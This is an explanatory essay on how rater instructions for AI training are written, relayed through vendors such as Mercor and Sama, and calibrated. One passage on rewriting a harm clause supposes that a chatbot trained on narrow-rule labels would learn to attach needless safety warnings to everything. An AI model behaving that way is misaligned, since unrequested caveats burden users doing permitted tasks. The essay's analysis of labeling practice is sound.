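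To test the approach, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot. In about half of them, people tried to make it break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a single general rule against statements that "could be considered harmful", which listed the specific harms as examples. New raters then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people making each judgment. They agreed more often about whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than about whether it broke the general one (0.37). The margins of error don't overlap, so the gain is probably real, though 0.53 still means a lot of disagreement.

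The narrow rules also led people to problems they would otherwise have missed. People trying to provoke general harm seldom thought of financial advice, even though it was on their list. The researchers also trained two models to classify conversations as breaking or following the rules. The model that was given the specific rule along with the conversation did better, scoring 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for one that predicted only whether any rule had been broken. This is weaker evidence for the rules themselves, because both models learned from the same rule-by-rule labels and differed in design as well as in whether they were given the rule.

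At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general rule as a catch-all, which can help identify new specific rules. This seems the best use for a vague word in rater instructions, though it shouldn't decide most of the labels.

A rule can be narrow in subject and still vague in wording. Sparrow's raters agreed poorly on the rule about microaggressions, which it describes as statements that communicate "some sort of bias" in subtle ways. The researchers also had trouble applying their own rules. When a user who wanted a boyfriend asked for someone kind "like you", Sparrow answered that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought that Sparrow had assumed the user's gender, until a colleague pointed out that the user had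 asked for a boyfriend. Another then objected that Sparrow hadn't made clear that it had no gender. The group concluded that Sparrow hadn't broken the first rule they considered but might have broken a different one.

### How Facebook moved from standards to rules

Lawyers distinguish standards, such as "Don't drive too fast," from rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. A standard states the purpose and relies on people to apply it sensibly. A rule is easier to enforce and leaves less room for bias, but a speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones.

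Facebook's first moderators worked from a broad standard. Charlotte Willner, who joined in about 2008, remembered her training as mostly "Feel bad? Take it down." When Dave Willner joined a small moderation team in November 2009, the guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", without explaining why. This worked while most moderators were in Palo Alto and resembled the users, who were largely American college students. But Facebook began outsourcing moderation after opening an office in Dublin in 2009, and it later set up a team in Hyderabad. Moderators no longer shared a background, and the volume of posts was growing.

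Dave Willner removed words that called for a value judgment. If you tell forty college students to delete all racist speech, he said, they won't agree about what is racist. Similarly, he said, moderators can't reliably delete photos of ugly outfits, but they can delete photos with orange hats in them. His first draft of the rules ran to about 15,000 words, and by 2018 the internal document had more than 80 pages. For threats, the company's policy manager, Jud Hoffman, and his team reduced context to four facts: time, place, method and target. Moderators removed any post that specified at least three.

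YouTube's rules changed in much the same way. In 2006 a team of ten worked from a one-page list of bullet points, which grew into a six-page booklet within months. As uploads increased and YouTube outsourced the work, exceptions accumulated. One followed a 2007 case in which the company removed a video of police beating an Egyptian protester, then restored it after learning what the footage showed.

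### The case for and against detail

Detailed rules make decisions more consistent, which matters when thousands of strangers do the work. Facebook's rules let a moderator in Hyderabad reach the same decision as one in Palo Alto, even if they don't share a culture. In experiments, Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules, and in the Twitter study by Röttger and colleagues, people with detailed guidelines agreed far more often than people with a one-line definition. Detailed rules are also easier to criticize. If a rule uses orange hats as a stand-in for ugly clothes, anyone can see that the stand-in is poor.

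Consistent decisions are not necessarily good ones. Facebook allowed attacks on institutions and religions but not on their members, so "I hate Islam" stayed up and "I hate Muslims" came down. Google's manual for search raters similarly distinguishes criticizing a doctrine from promoting hatred of its followers. The distinction is defensible, but many people who saw both posts would find the results odd. The test for threats can also produce odd results. A moderator who applied it literally would leave up "I'll kill my brother on Friday" because the post specifies only a target and a time.

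Rules can also defeat their own purpose. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts that after the Boston Marathon bombing, moderators correctly applied the rule on graphic violence and removed a photograph of the attack, but executives put it back because it was newsworthy. Hoffman said bullying was hard to moderate because it depends on a history between two people that moderators can't see. Facebook settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that some people used this to get rid of posts that weren't bullying.

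These failures would be harder to spot in rater instructions, because there are no users to complain about absurd labels. AI companies need rules to handle volume as much as Facebook did, so they can't simply go back to a page of general principles. Razeghi argues that listing more principles can't close the gap between a principle and a case, and recommends recording the reasons for each judgment so that others can review them. Mercor's request that raters explain their trade-offs is a modest version of this. Explaining takes time on every item, so it suits hard cases better than routine ones.

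### One clause in three rewrites

Suppose a policy contains the clause "Answers must not give harmful advice." It settles flagrant cases, such as an answer that recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, and leaves the rest to the rater. A writer might tighten it in three steps:

- **Add a definition.** Advice is harmful if following it would probably hurt the user or someone else, physically or financially.
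- **Replace the definition with narrow rules.** Mark an answer harmful if (a) following it could kill or seriously injure someone and it leaves out the usual precaution, or (b) it explains how to steal from, defraud or attack someone.
- **Add exceptions.** Rule (a) doesn't apply to everyday activities. Rule (b) doesn't apply if the user wants to protect themselves.

The table applies each rewrite literally to five invented answers.

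| Answer | With the definition | With the narrow rules | With the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes pickpockets' tricks to a traveler | Not harmful | Harmful | Not harmful |
| Says to can green beans at home in a pot of boiling water | Not harmful | Harmful | Unclear |
| Recommends a cheaper plumber | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Gives a cycling route without mentioning a helmet | Not harmful | Harmful | Not harmful |
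| Advises ignoring a grieving friend's calls | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |

The definition settles the pickpocket answer by testing for probable harm, but the same test allows the advice about green beans. Boiling water doesn't reliably kill the spores that cause botulism, which can be fatal, but most people who followed the advice would be fine, so it wouldn't "probably" hurt anyone. The word "financially" makes good advice about plumbers count as harmful, because the more expensive plumber loses a customer.

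The narrow rules correct both mistakes but create new ones. The traveler's answer now explains how to steal, and the cycling route leaves out a precaution against a fatal accident. If raters labeled many answers this way, a company's chatbot would probably learn to attach safety warnings to everything. No rewrite covers the advice about the grieving friend, because the definition mentioned only physical and financial harm and the rules never restored emotional harm. A rater could at least have objected to that advice under the original clause.

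The exceptions cover the traveler and the cyclist. But a thief can easily exploit them by claiming to want protection and then asking for finer points of technique. They also make the green beans case unclear again, because many people would call home canning an everyday activity.

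## Passing instructions through vendors and subcontractors

The exceptions that allow the pickpocket answer help only if the rater knows about them. Suppose a project manager at a vendor shortens the rules to "mark anything that explains how to steal" to save time. Every rater on the project will then fail the traveler's answer. The AI company will receive the labels but may never see the shortened instruction.

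That case is invented, but it could happen at many points in a real project. The table shows a long version of the chain, pieced together from several reported cases. Many projects skip a link, and some add more.

| Link | What happens to the instructions | What tends to stay behind | Can a question travel back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy author to research team | A clause becomes a scale, a taxonomy or a checklist | The authors' doubts and disagreements | Easily, since they are colleagues |
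| Research team to vendor | The checklist becomes a document with a price and a deadline | What the data is for | Yes, usually through one contact on each side |
| Vendor to recruiter or subcontractor | The task becomes a job advertisement or a parcel of work | The client's name | Probably seldom |
| Vendor to team lead | The document becomes a briefing, sometimes in another language | The purpose, if the vendor knew it | Yes, if the lead knows whom to ask |
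| Team lead to rater | The briefing becomes chat messages and corrections | The reasons for the corrections | Yes, but often only as far as the lead |

### Inside two annotation companies

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes the lower half of the chain in the most detail. In mid-2019, the researchers did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Their 24 interviews also included managers at three larger vendors and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labels.

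One of the Sofia company's clients, a Spanish firm, wanted raters to outline the damage in photographs of cars, and sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions and sample pictures. Eva, the vendor's founder, believed that the client was building an app for insurers, though she was vague on the details. She explained the instructions to the raters in English, and Ali, who ran the project day to day, translated them into Arabic for those who needed it. The raters then went home and sent their questions to Ali on Slack. Ali didn't know what the labels were for and hadn't asked, because the instructions normally contained "all we need". Knowing that the labels would help to process insurance claims would have given Ali some basis for deciding whether a faint scuff counted as damage, but Ali had only the PDF to go on.

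At the Buenos Aires company, raters took questions to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to a contact at the client. The client had the last word, but only on questions that nobody below could answer, so most answers probably came from people who had never spoken to the client. In one project, a trial for a large local corporation, the team had to invent its own categories for vehicles entering a gas station and argued over whether an SUV was a car. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said.

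A good channel for questions doesn't help when the instructions look complete to raters, because they may not ask any. In a third project, raters in Sofia sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a few lines of instructions in an email. The email listed seven ethnic labels, and none of them obviously fits someone from the Middle East, where the company's raters came from. Yet the raters found the work easy, and Ali remembered it as the project nobody had asked him about.

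Miceli and colleagues argue that clients and managers shape labels more than raters' own outlooks do, because raters assume that people higher up know the right answer. Earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to the raters' outlooks. If Miceli and colleagues are correct, a company that replaced its raters but kept the same vendor might see little change in its labels. Agreement among one vendor's raters would also be poor evidence that they understand the policy as intended, since they may all have learned the same mistake from one team lead. Miceli and colleagues observed people at work but didn't measure the labels, so they can't say how large the effect is. The work they observed, outlining dents, is also very different from judging a chatbot's manners. However, managers they interviewed elsewhere said that similar layers of clients and managers were normal in the industry.

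### Working for "the client"

Chatbot projects also impose much stricter secrecy. For *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them through Mercor. Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

One of the workers, a former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya, was recruited through a LinkedIn post for copywriting jobs from a different company, Crossing Hurdles. After an AI interviewed her, Mercor put her on a project whose managers referred only to "the client" and never explained the project's purpose. Workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. Recruiting emails are similarly vague. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026)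 quotes one from late November that mentions "the research teams behind leading AI models".

Secrecy matters most when instructions use words like "appropriate". On her second project, Katya rated real conversations in which people, apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, practiced their English with a chatbot. One criterion was whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, but she couldn't find out whether she was rating a language tutor or a general assistant. A tutor should probably correct mistakes, while a general assistant probably shouldn't unless asked, so the right tone for one may be wrong for the other.

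AI companies have reasons for secrecy. Rater instructions can reveal a company's weak points and plans to competitors, and raters can't favor a company's model if they don't know which answers it wrote. But a company can hide its name and still explain that the users are learning English. Vendors may not have that explanation to pass on. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that labs don't tell vendors what work they will need, so vendors inevitably keep their workers uninformed too.

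Companies sometimes withhold their reasons on purpose. Contractors on OpenAI projects may not use AI in their work, and *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies have dismissed several of them for doing so. The ban makes sense, because a rater who asks a chatbot for the answer submits the chatbot's reading of the policy instead of a human one. An internal document tells the contractors who review others' work not to explain why they suspect AI, since cheats could then hide it better. It also tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to rely on detection software. Cox's sources said the signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and finishing very quickly.

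This policy probably catches some cheats, but it also means that an honest rater who often uses dashes can't learn what the reviewer objected to or challenge the reviewer's hunch. In Slack channels, contractors post examples and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes, and that people lose their jobs over AI "all the time". Cox spoke to only a few people, all anonymous, so the number of dismissals and the share that were mistaken are unknown.

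### Pay and the time to read

The Sofia company paid its freelancers per picture and sometimes per annotation. A Venezuelan worker in Colombia, quoted by the news agency AFP in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task on five platforms. Under piece rates, raters earn nothing for ten minutes spent rereading a confusing instruction. Instructions can add to this pressure. Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reproduces instructions for labeling laser scans under which raters could be banned for mistakes and would not be paid for work on scans with a certain defect. These rules give raters good reason to skip an odd case without reporting it.

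Hourly pay doesn't solve the problem if the vendor also sets a target time. Mercor used monitoring software to track its workers to the second. Chris, a television producer who feared that Mercor would drop him for slowness, told Dzieza that he switched the software off while he read the instructions. That meant he read them unpaid, which gave him a direct incentive to skim. Another worker, who wrote requests meant to defeat a model, turned to Copilot and ChatGPT for help after her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. Cox reports that reviewers look for suspicious speed, so raters can get into trouble for working too fast as well as too slowly.

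*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. Of the respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for work, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. The union campaigns for these workers and may well have reached the unhappier ones, so the percentages are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. They also reflect workers' opinions of their training, not how many labels they got wrong.

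### Projects that stop overnight

Raters learn a policy partly by applying it, but many projects don't give them enough time to do so. AI companies order a batch of data, pause the work to see how the data affects the model, and then often ask for something slightly different. The new instructions may take longer to follow than the vendor's price allowed for, so the vendor cuts pay or rushes the raters. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later.

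In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people had been tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same work for $16 an hour on a new project, Nova. Thousands of people joined a Slack workspace where Mercor had deleted the support and help channels and switched off direct messages. They found no team leads, so nobody was available to interpret the tagging instructions. The questions a worker named Lindsay recalled included "What am I supposed to do?" and whether everyone had to repeat the assessments they had already passed.

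Mercor told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The company has also said that it gives as much notice as possible, according to an article by the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, excerpted by Longreads. Fowler went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor's explanation is a fair account of the business, but it doesn't help a rater who has to learn a new reading of "appropriate" every two weeks.

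Workers told Dzieza that young, inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. Chris said that the reply to a request for guidance could be a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment". This left the decision to the rater, but Chris believed he would lose the job if he guessed wrong. Raters in that position will probably go by whatever their reviewer accepted last time, which may have little to do with the client's policy.

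### The question from Nairobi

The best-documented question from a rater to an AI company comes from a project in Kenya. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to the outsourcing company Sama, whose staff labeled them for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of documents and interviews with four workers.

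In early March 2022 one of Sama's labelers read an explicit story that began with a rape and in which the victim later appeared to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers in writing whether to label the passage as sexual violence. The answer depended on whether the category covered the whole passage or only how it ended, and a filter trained on the wrong answer could learn that an assault doesn't count if the victim later appears to consent. The document that Perrigo saw records no reply. OpenAI declined to comment and the labeler didn't answer an interview request, so it's unclear whether she got a reply some other way. Sama had also decided in February to end its work for OpenAI, so the question may have been overlooked in the last weeks of the contract.

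The labeler at least had a channel to the researchers, which most of Mercor's workers seem to lack, but she had very little time. Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and 1,000 words take about four minutes to read. Sama disputed that quota and said it was 70 passages, or nearly eight minutes each. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama managed the workers' pay and counseling. If so, the researchers who needed careful judgments didn't decide how long workers could spend on each one.

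A second misunderstanding involved a pilot project in which Sama collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI. According to a billing document, the first batch of 1,400 images included some in a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. OpenAI says that it never wanted such images and calls the episode a miscommunication. Sama says that its agreement didn't mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories after work had begun. It also says that its own staff failed to put the request through the proper checks. The two accounts can't be fully reconciled, but both companies describe instructions that changed meaning as they passed from one office to the next, even though almost everyone would agree on the policy for this category.

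In this case, Sama's East Africa team raised the alarm, and the company's executives ended the pilot. Evidently, a warning about serious legal and moral danger can get through a vendor chain where an ordinary question about a borderline story gets lost.

### What the moderators' record adds

Social media companies have outsourced this kind of judgment for longer. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, estimates that about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by vendors. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early rules, told Barrett that the move to outsourcing around 2010 was "strictly a business-ops decision" about cost and flexibility. Barrett argues that outsourcing made moderation decisions worse, partly because moderators at chaotic vendor sites were distracted by disputes with the reviewers who checked their work. The scholar Sarah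 Roberts suggested another motive for outsourcing, telling Barrett that it gives platforms "plausible deniability".

Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that Facebook's moderators got more than one case in ten wrong. When the news organization ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 decisions that readers had sent in because they looked wrong, the company admitted 22 mistakes. Neither figure shows whether vendors' staff made more errors than Facebook's own employees, who might have made as many with the same rules and volume. Barrett had to rely on former moderators because Facebook refused requests to visit its sites. When the pandemic sent moderators home in March 2020, Zuckerberg assigned some of the most sensitive material, such as posts about suicide, to full-time employees. This may suggest that he thought employees judged better, but privacy was also a reason for keeping work away from moderators'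 homes.

Barrett recommends that platforms hire moderators directly, double their number and appoint a senior official to oversee the work. Direct employment would remove several links from the chain, but the team leads and time pressure would remain, and moderators in a large company might still be unable to find the person who wrote a rule.

### What vendors provide

An AI company may need Malay speakers one month and organic chemists the next. Vendors can find them, which is a better argument for outsourcing than cost. Outlier, a subsidiary of the vendor Scale AI, advertises for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can code in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour, according to AFP. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, discusses why the company pays poets $150 an hour. Journalists can judge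 whether a paragraph is clear, and the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work as essentially editorial. Barrett blames Facebook's failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia partly on a shortage of moderators who understood local languages, and instructions from California could not have made up for that shortage.

Vendors also supply some supervision. Sama said its $12.50 hourly rate, several times what workers took home, covered quality analysts and team leaders as well as wages. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced labeling in India, reports that companies moved from crowdwork to vendors "ostensibly for better quality control". *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), which drew on interviews at annotation companies, found that formal employment can bring pensions and insurance but concluded that the procedures served companies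 and clients more than workers. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task at any time. Many workers like the money. Contractors quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) call Mercor's pay excellent, and Dzieza met a playwright earning $10,000 a month.

Expertise doesn't replace instructions, though. A lawyer can tell whether a contract clause is valid without knowing whether the client wants its chatbot to offer that opinion to the public. The more a label depends on the client's preferences, the less a vendor's experts can make up for a missing explanation.

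### Keeping the intent attached

The simplest remedy is to let raters talk to the people who wrote the instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT team and Anthropic's researchers both did this in 2022, but with only a few dozen raters each. According to one of the documents Cox obtained, OpenAI's contractors number more than 10,000 across various projects, and a single chat room for all of them would resemble Project Nova's.

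Larger projects need an intermediary, and it matters what that person knows. Ali followed good practice by answering questions promptly, calling raters into the office when their work diverged and keeping a Slack channel for each project. He could have done more if he had been given two more sentences about the insurance app and the name of someone at the Spanish company who could settle doubtful cases. Mercor's early workers told Dzieza they valued having human supervisors to go to. A vendor's contract could require the AI company to name a policy contact for each project, keep that contact in place until the last batch is finished, and reply to questions within a fixed time.

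Paying raters to read the instructions would cost little, as would keeping the instructions, help channels and team leads in place when a project pauses so that the same people can resume with the same understanding. Miceli and colleagues also recommend that clients record whose product the labels are for, who chose the categories and who resolved disagreements, because at the companies they studied nobody could work this out afterward.

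There is little direct evidence that explanations improve labels, and the cases above come mostly from unhappy workers and critical researchers. An AI company could test the idea by giving half its raters a rule and the other half the same rule with the reason behind it. It would then compare each group's labels with those of the person who wrote the rule, using cases that person hadn't foreseen.

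## Training raters and running calibration sessions

Good training teaches raters to interpret the policy the same way before their labels count. Much of this training happens in calibration sessions, where raters who have separately labeled the same items compare their answers and agree on what the instructions mean.

### The procedure

Published projects often skip or merge steps, but a full program runs roughly like this:

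1. Candidates take a screening test, labeling a few dozen items whose answers the project already knows.
2. Those who pass study the instructions and some worked examples.
3. Everyone labels the same pilot batch without talking to the others.
4. The session leader compares the labels and lists the items that split the group.
5. The raters meet and explain their answers on those items.
6. Someone with authority over the policy rules on how it applies, or rewrites the wording.
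7. The raters label a second batch, again alone.
8. The group meets at intervals to catch drift, a gradual change in how raters apply instructions that haven't changed.

Candidates for *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of posts about online rumors, had 40 minutes of training and then labeled 60 examples that three researchers had already labeled. The researchers kept the candidates who agreed closely with them. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of online comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, set the pass mark at a kappa of 0.65, and all 14 raters passed. A test that everyone passes can still be useful for identifying the lowest scorers to watch in the pilot batch.

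*SafeTutors* (2026), which tests the safety of AI tutors, uses a sensible procedure for training raters. For each of 11 kinds of risk, raters study one clearly safe answer, one clearly unsafe answer and one borderline answer, with the reasons for each label. They probably learn the most from the borderline answers. They then label a pilot batch of 15 or 30 items, discuss their disagreements and start the real work only if they matched at least 80% of the preset labels.

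In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored 10 pieces of chatbot advice from 0 to 3 and discussed every piece on which their scores differed by two points or more. The researchers didn't grade this round, which seems wise, since raters who fear for their jobs will guess what the session leader wants. But an ambiguous phrase can also cause a one-point difference, so a cutoff like this saves time but may miss some ambiguities.

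After a calibration discussion, the team has to add its ruling to the written instructions. Three raters who scored recordings for *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) met with a moderator and agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of their scoring guide. They left the guide unchanged and kept only informal notes, so a rater who joined later would have started from the same ambiguous wording.

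The second batch should contain new items. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two raters judged 120 records of AI agents at work and, on one question, agreed on only 65% of them. They met once, revised the guidelines and relabeled the same records separately, and agreement rose to 74%. The researchers had committed in advance to a single meeting so that they wouldn't repeat the exercise until agreement looked high enough. But the raters had already seen every record, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

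In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten raters labeled three batches of 50 documents, with a discussion and a revision of the guidelines after each batch. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.67 to 0.72 to 0.88, and the process took one month of a three-month project. Agreement doesn't always improve steadily. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), a study of supportive conversations, kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.43 after the team simplified its procedure, then rose to 0.64 and 0.67 in the next two rounds.

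### Who attends and who decides

Every rater who labeled the batch should attend, along with a session leader and the person who wrote the clause, or at least a policy contact who can speak for that person. The raters should explain their answers before anyone with authority speaks. Miceli and colleagues found that raters tend to assume people higher up know the right answer, so if the policy author speaks first, raters may not offer other readings.

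If the company wants raters to apply its own policy, the policy's author should decide what a clause means, even when most raters read it differently. A vendor's team lead can settle practical matters, such as which button to press for an answer in the wrong language, but should pass questions about meaning to the author.

Raters should have more say when they know something the researchers don't. *Finding Trolls Under Bridges* (2022), a project on folklore motifs, hired pairs of Irish, Jewish and Puerto Rican raters to label motifs from their own cultures. They met for two hours every week to settle their labels and were not allowed to discuss them beforehand. This rule is worth copying because the session leader can't see where the instructions are unclear if raters have already resolved their disagreements.

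### A session from start to finish

In an invented example, an AI company's privacy policy contains the clause "Answers must not reveal personal details about private individuals." Six raters at a vendor each label the same 40 answers as breaking the policy or not, and they disagree on seven.

Three of the splits have separate causes. One rater clicked the wrong button. Two raters failed a harmless answer because the user's request was intrusive. The third split concerns the medical history of a man who died in 1931, and the raters disagree about whether the dead have a right to privacy. The other four splits all come from the phrase "private individuals":

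| What the answer reveals | Raters who called it a violation | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A head teacher's work email address | 3 of 6 | Allowed |
| The town where a bakery owner lives | 4 of 6 | Violation |
| The employer of a woman whose complaint about an airline went viral | 2 of 6 | Violation |
| The ages of a city councillor's children | 3 of 6 | Violation |

Ines passed the answer about the children because a councillor is a public figure, but Marek failed it because the children aren't. Ines replies that almost nobody outside the town has heard of the head teacher either, yet the school prints her email address on every letter home. Marek agrees that failing that answer would be silly. The policy's author, who has kept quiet until now, admits she was picturing celebrities when she wrote the clause and didn't think about people who are public in only one part of their lives.

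She rules that raters should consider what the detail is about and ignore how famous the person is. An answer may give details of someone's public role, but any other detail is a violation unless the person has published it. She takes the question about the dead man back to her colleagues. A majority vote would have passed the answer about the woman's employer and tied on two of the others.

The raters then label 40 new answers, with about as many details about named people as before. They split on three, and only one of those splits involves the clause. In that case, the answer gives a film star's date of birth, which the star never published but every fan knows. The ruling caused this split, so the author adds an exception for facts that are already widely known. The exception will need a further ruling to cover private facts that become widely known through a leak, such as a home address.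 The fall from four splits over the clause to one is encouraging, but with so few relevant answers it could be luck.

### Understanding the policy or learning the leader

After the calibration session, the six raters may agree more because they now understand the clause. It may also be because they noticed that the session leader dislikes any mention of children. The agreement score would rise either way. If the leader wrote the policy, learning her preferences does some good, but nobody can send them to a second vendor in a document. If the leader is a vendor's team lead, the raters may be learning an interpretation that the AI company never chose.

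New items that fall under the same clause are an easy way to check what raters have learned. The author labels them privately before the session and includes some that look nothing like the cases under discussion, such as a dentist's vacation photos. Raters who have only memorized verdicts will disagree again on these. If they agree with one another and with the author, they have learned something more general, though it could still be a sense of her preferences.

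A second team can help show how much of the raters' interpretation comes from the written guidance and how much from their leader's preferences. It gets the same instructions and written ruling but a different leader, and both teams label the same new items. If each team agrees internally but the two differ from each other, much of their interpretation came from the calibration sessions. Agreement between the teams is good evidence that the interpretation came from the document, unless the vendor recruited both from the same narrow group.

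Replacing a rater partway through a project tests whether the written guidelines work for someone who missed the earlier discussions. *Concept Annotation for Intelligent Textbooks* (2020) describes a team that replaced one of its three raters after eleven weeks to see how well its code book would work for a new person. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a similar change, in which a PhD student took over from a psychology professor. All three raters agreed on 62% of texts before the change and 39% after it, even though the project had just introduced a more explicit rule. The two remaining raters agreed with each other about as often as before. They found stigma in 30% and 25% of the texts, while the newcomer found it in 67%. The pair evidently shared a threshold that the written rule didn't convey.

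Discussion can also raise agreement on the items people discussed without raising it on others. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, trainees' agreement with the reference labels rose from 65% to 92% after they saw those labels and revised their answers. The researchers warn that the 92% doesn't measure independent agreement.

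There is little controlled evidence on the effect of discussion itself. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reports higher agreement after group training than in an earlier, conventional labeling job, but the two projects also differed in other ways. One rater said the group "spent a lot of time debating on how we interpret the definitions", and another advised leaving the definitions open until after the training week.

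In an experiment reported in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), groups of students who saw a model's suggested labels agreed with one another much more than a group that saw none. They were also more accurate on test items, where the suggestions matched the experts' labels at least 94% of the time. The students tended to accept the suggestions, so poor ones might have raised agreement too. A confident session leader could also raise agreement even when their guidance is poor, although the experiment didn't test that.

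### Training at OpenAI and Facebook

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an early example of close supervision of labelers in training a language model. Labelers on an earlier project hadn't been judging the quality its researchers had in mind, so the researchers on this one first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, discussed the disagreements, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group.

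New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the weakest performers. They also held office hours and occasional video calls. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Yet dropping the labels of workers who agreed less didn't improve the reward model. Those labels may have contained useful judgments, or the benefit of more data may have outweighed the extra errors.

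Meta says in *How review teams are trained* (2024) that Facebook's moderators spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practice on a copy of the review system. Each moderator gets a report on which policies they apply accurately and which they need to practice more. They later get refresher sessions and policy updates.

Vice's *How Facebook Trains Content Moderators*, a June 2018 interview, adds that recruits first shadowed experienced moderators and took tests of perhaps 20 or 30 items on each type of abuse. A spokesperson said that Facebook responded to repeated errors either by retraining or by checking for gaps in the policy or the tools. This makes sense because a rule that many trained people get wrong may be a bad rule. Neither account gives an accuracy rate, so it isn't clear how much the 80 hours achieve.

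### Catching drift

Some change in a rater's labels over time is ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, but only 59% when their original preference had been slight. Labels under a written rule should be steadier than these personal preferences, but one rater changing a few borderline labels doesn't mean the whole team has drifted.

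OpenAI's summarization team checked for drift by including comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. If labelers began to favor one source more often, their standards had probably changed. The rate at which they favored each source stayed roughly constant. A policy project could similarly mix comparable borderline cases into each month's work, in addition to regularly scoring individual raters.

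For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), political science students divided French citizens' comments into separate arguments. A third of the way through, the researchers called a meeting about the comments on which two raters had differed most. The average difference between raters then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 means identical divisions. The fall is small, and the raters might have improved with practice anyway, though the researchers say the meeting helped greatly. The rater who couldn't attend got a written report, which larger projects could easily provide too.

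### Training away dissent

A rater who believes that the dead deserve privacy may apply a rule that gives them none after a calibration session, and the label won't record the disagreement. This matters more if the raters in the session have similar backgrounds. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found that agreement about argument quality was always lower across groups of raters than within the more consistent of the groups, so raters in a session with only one group may never hear another group's objections.

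Pursuing agreement can also produce absurd labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a UCLA study that sorted television shows by violence. Its raters agreed well, but the study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and pilots but warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. For subjective tasks, they prefer to rely on people's ordinary understanding and expect some disagreement.

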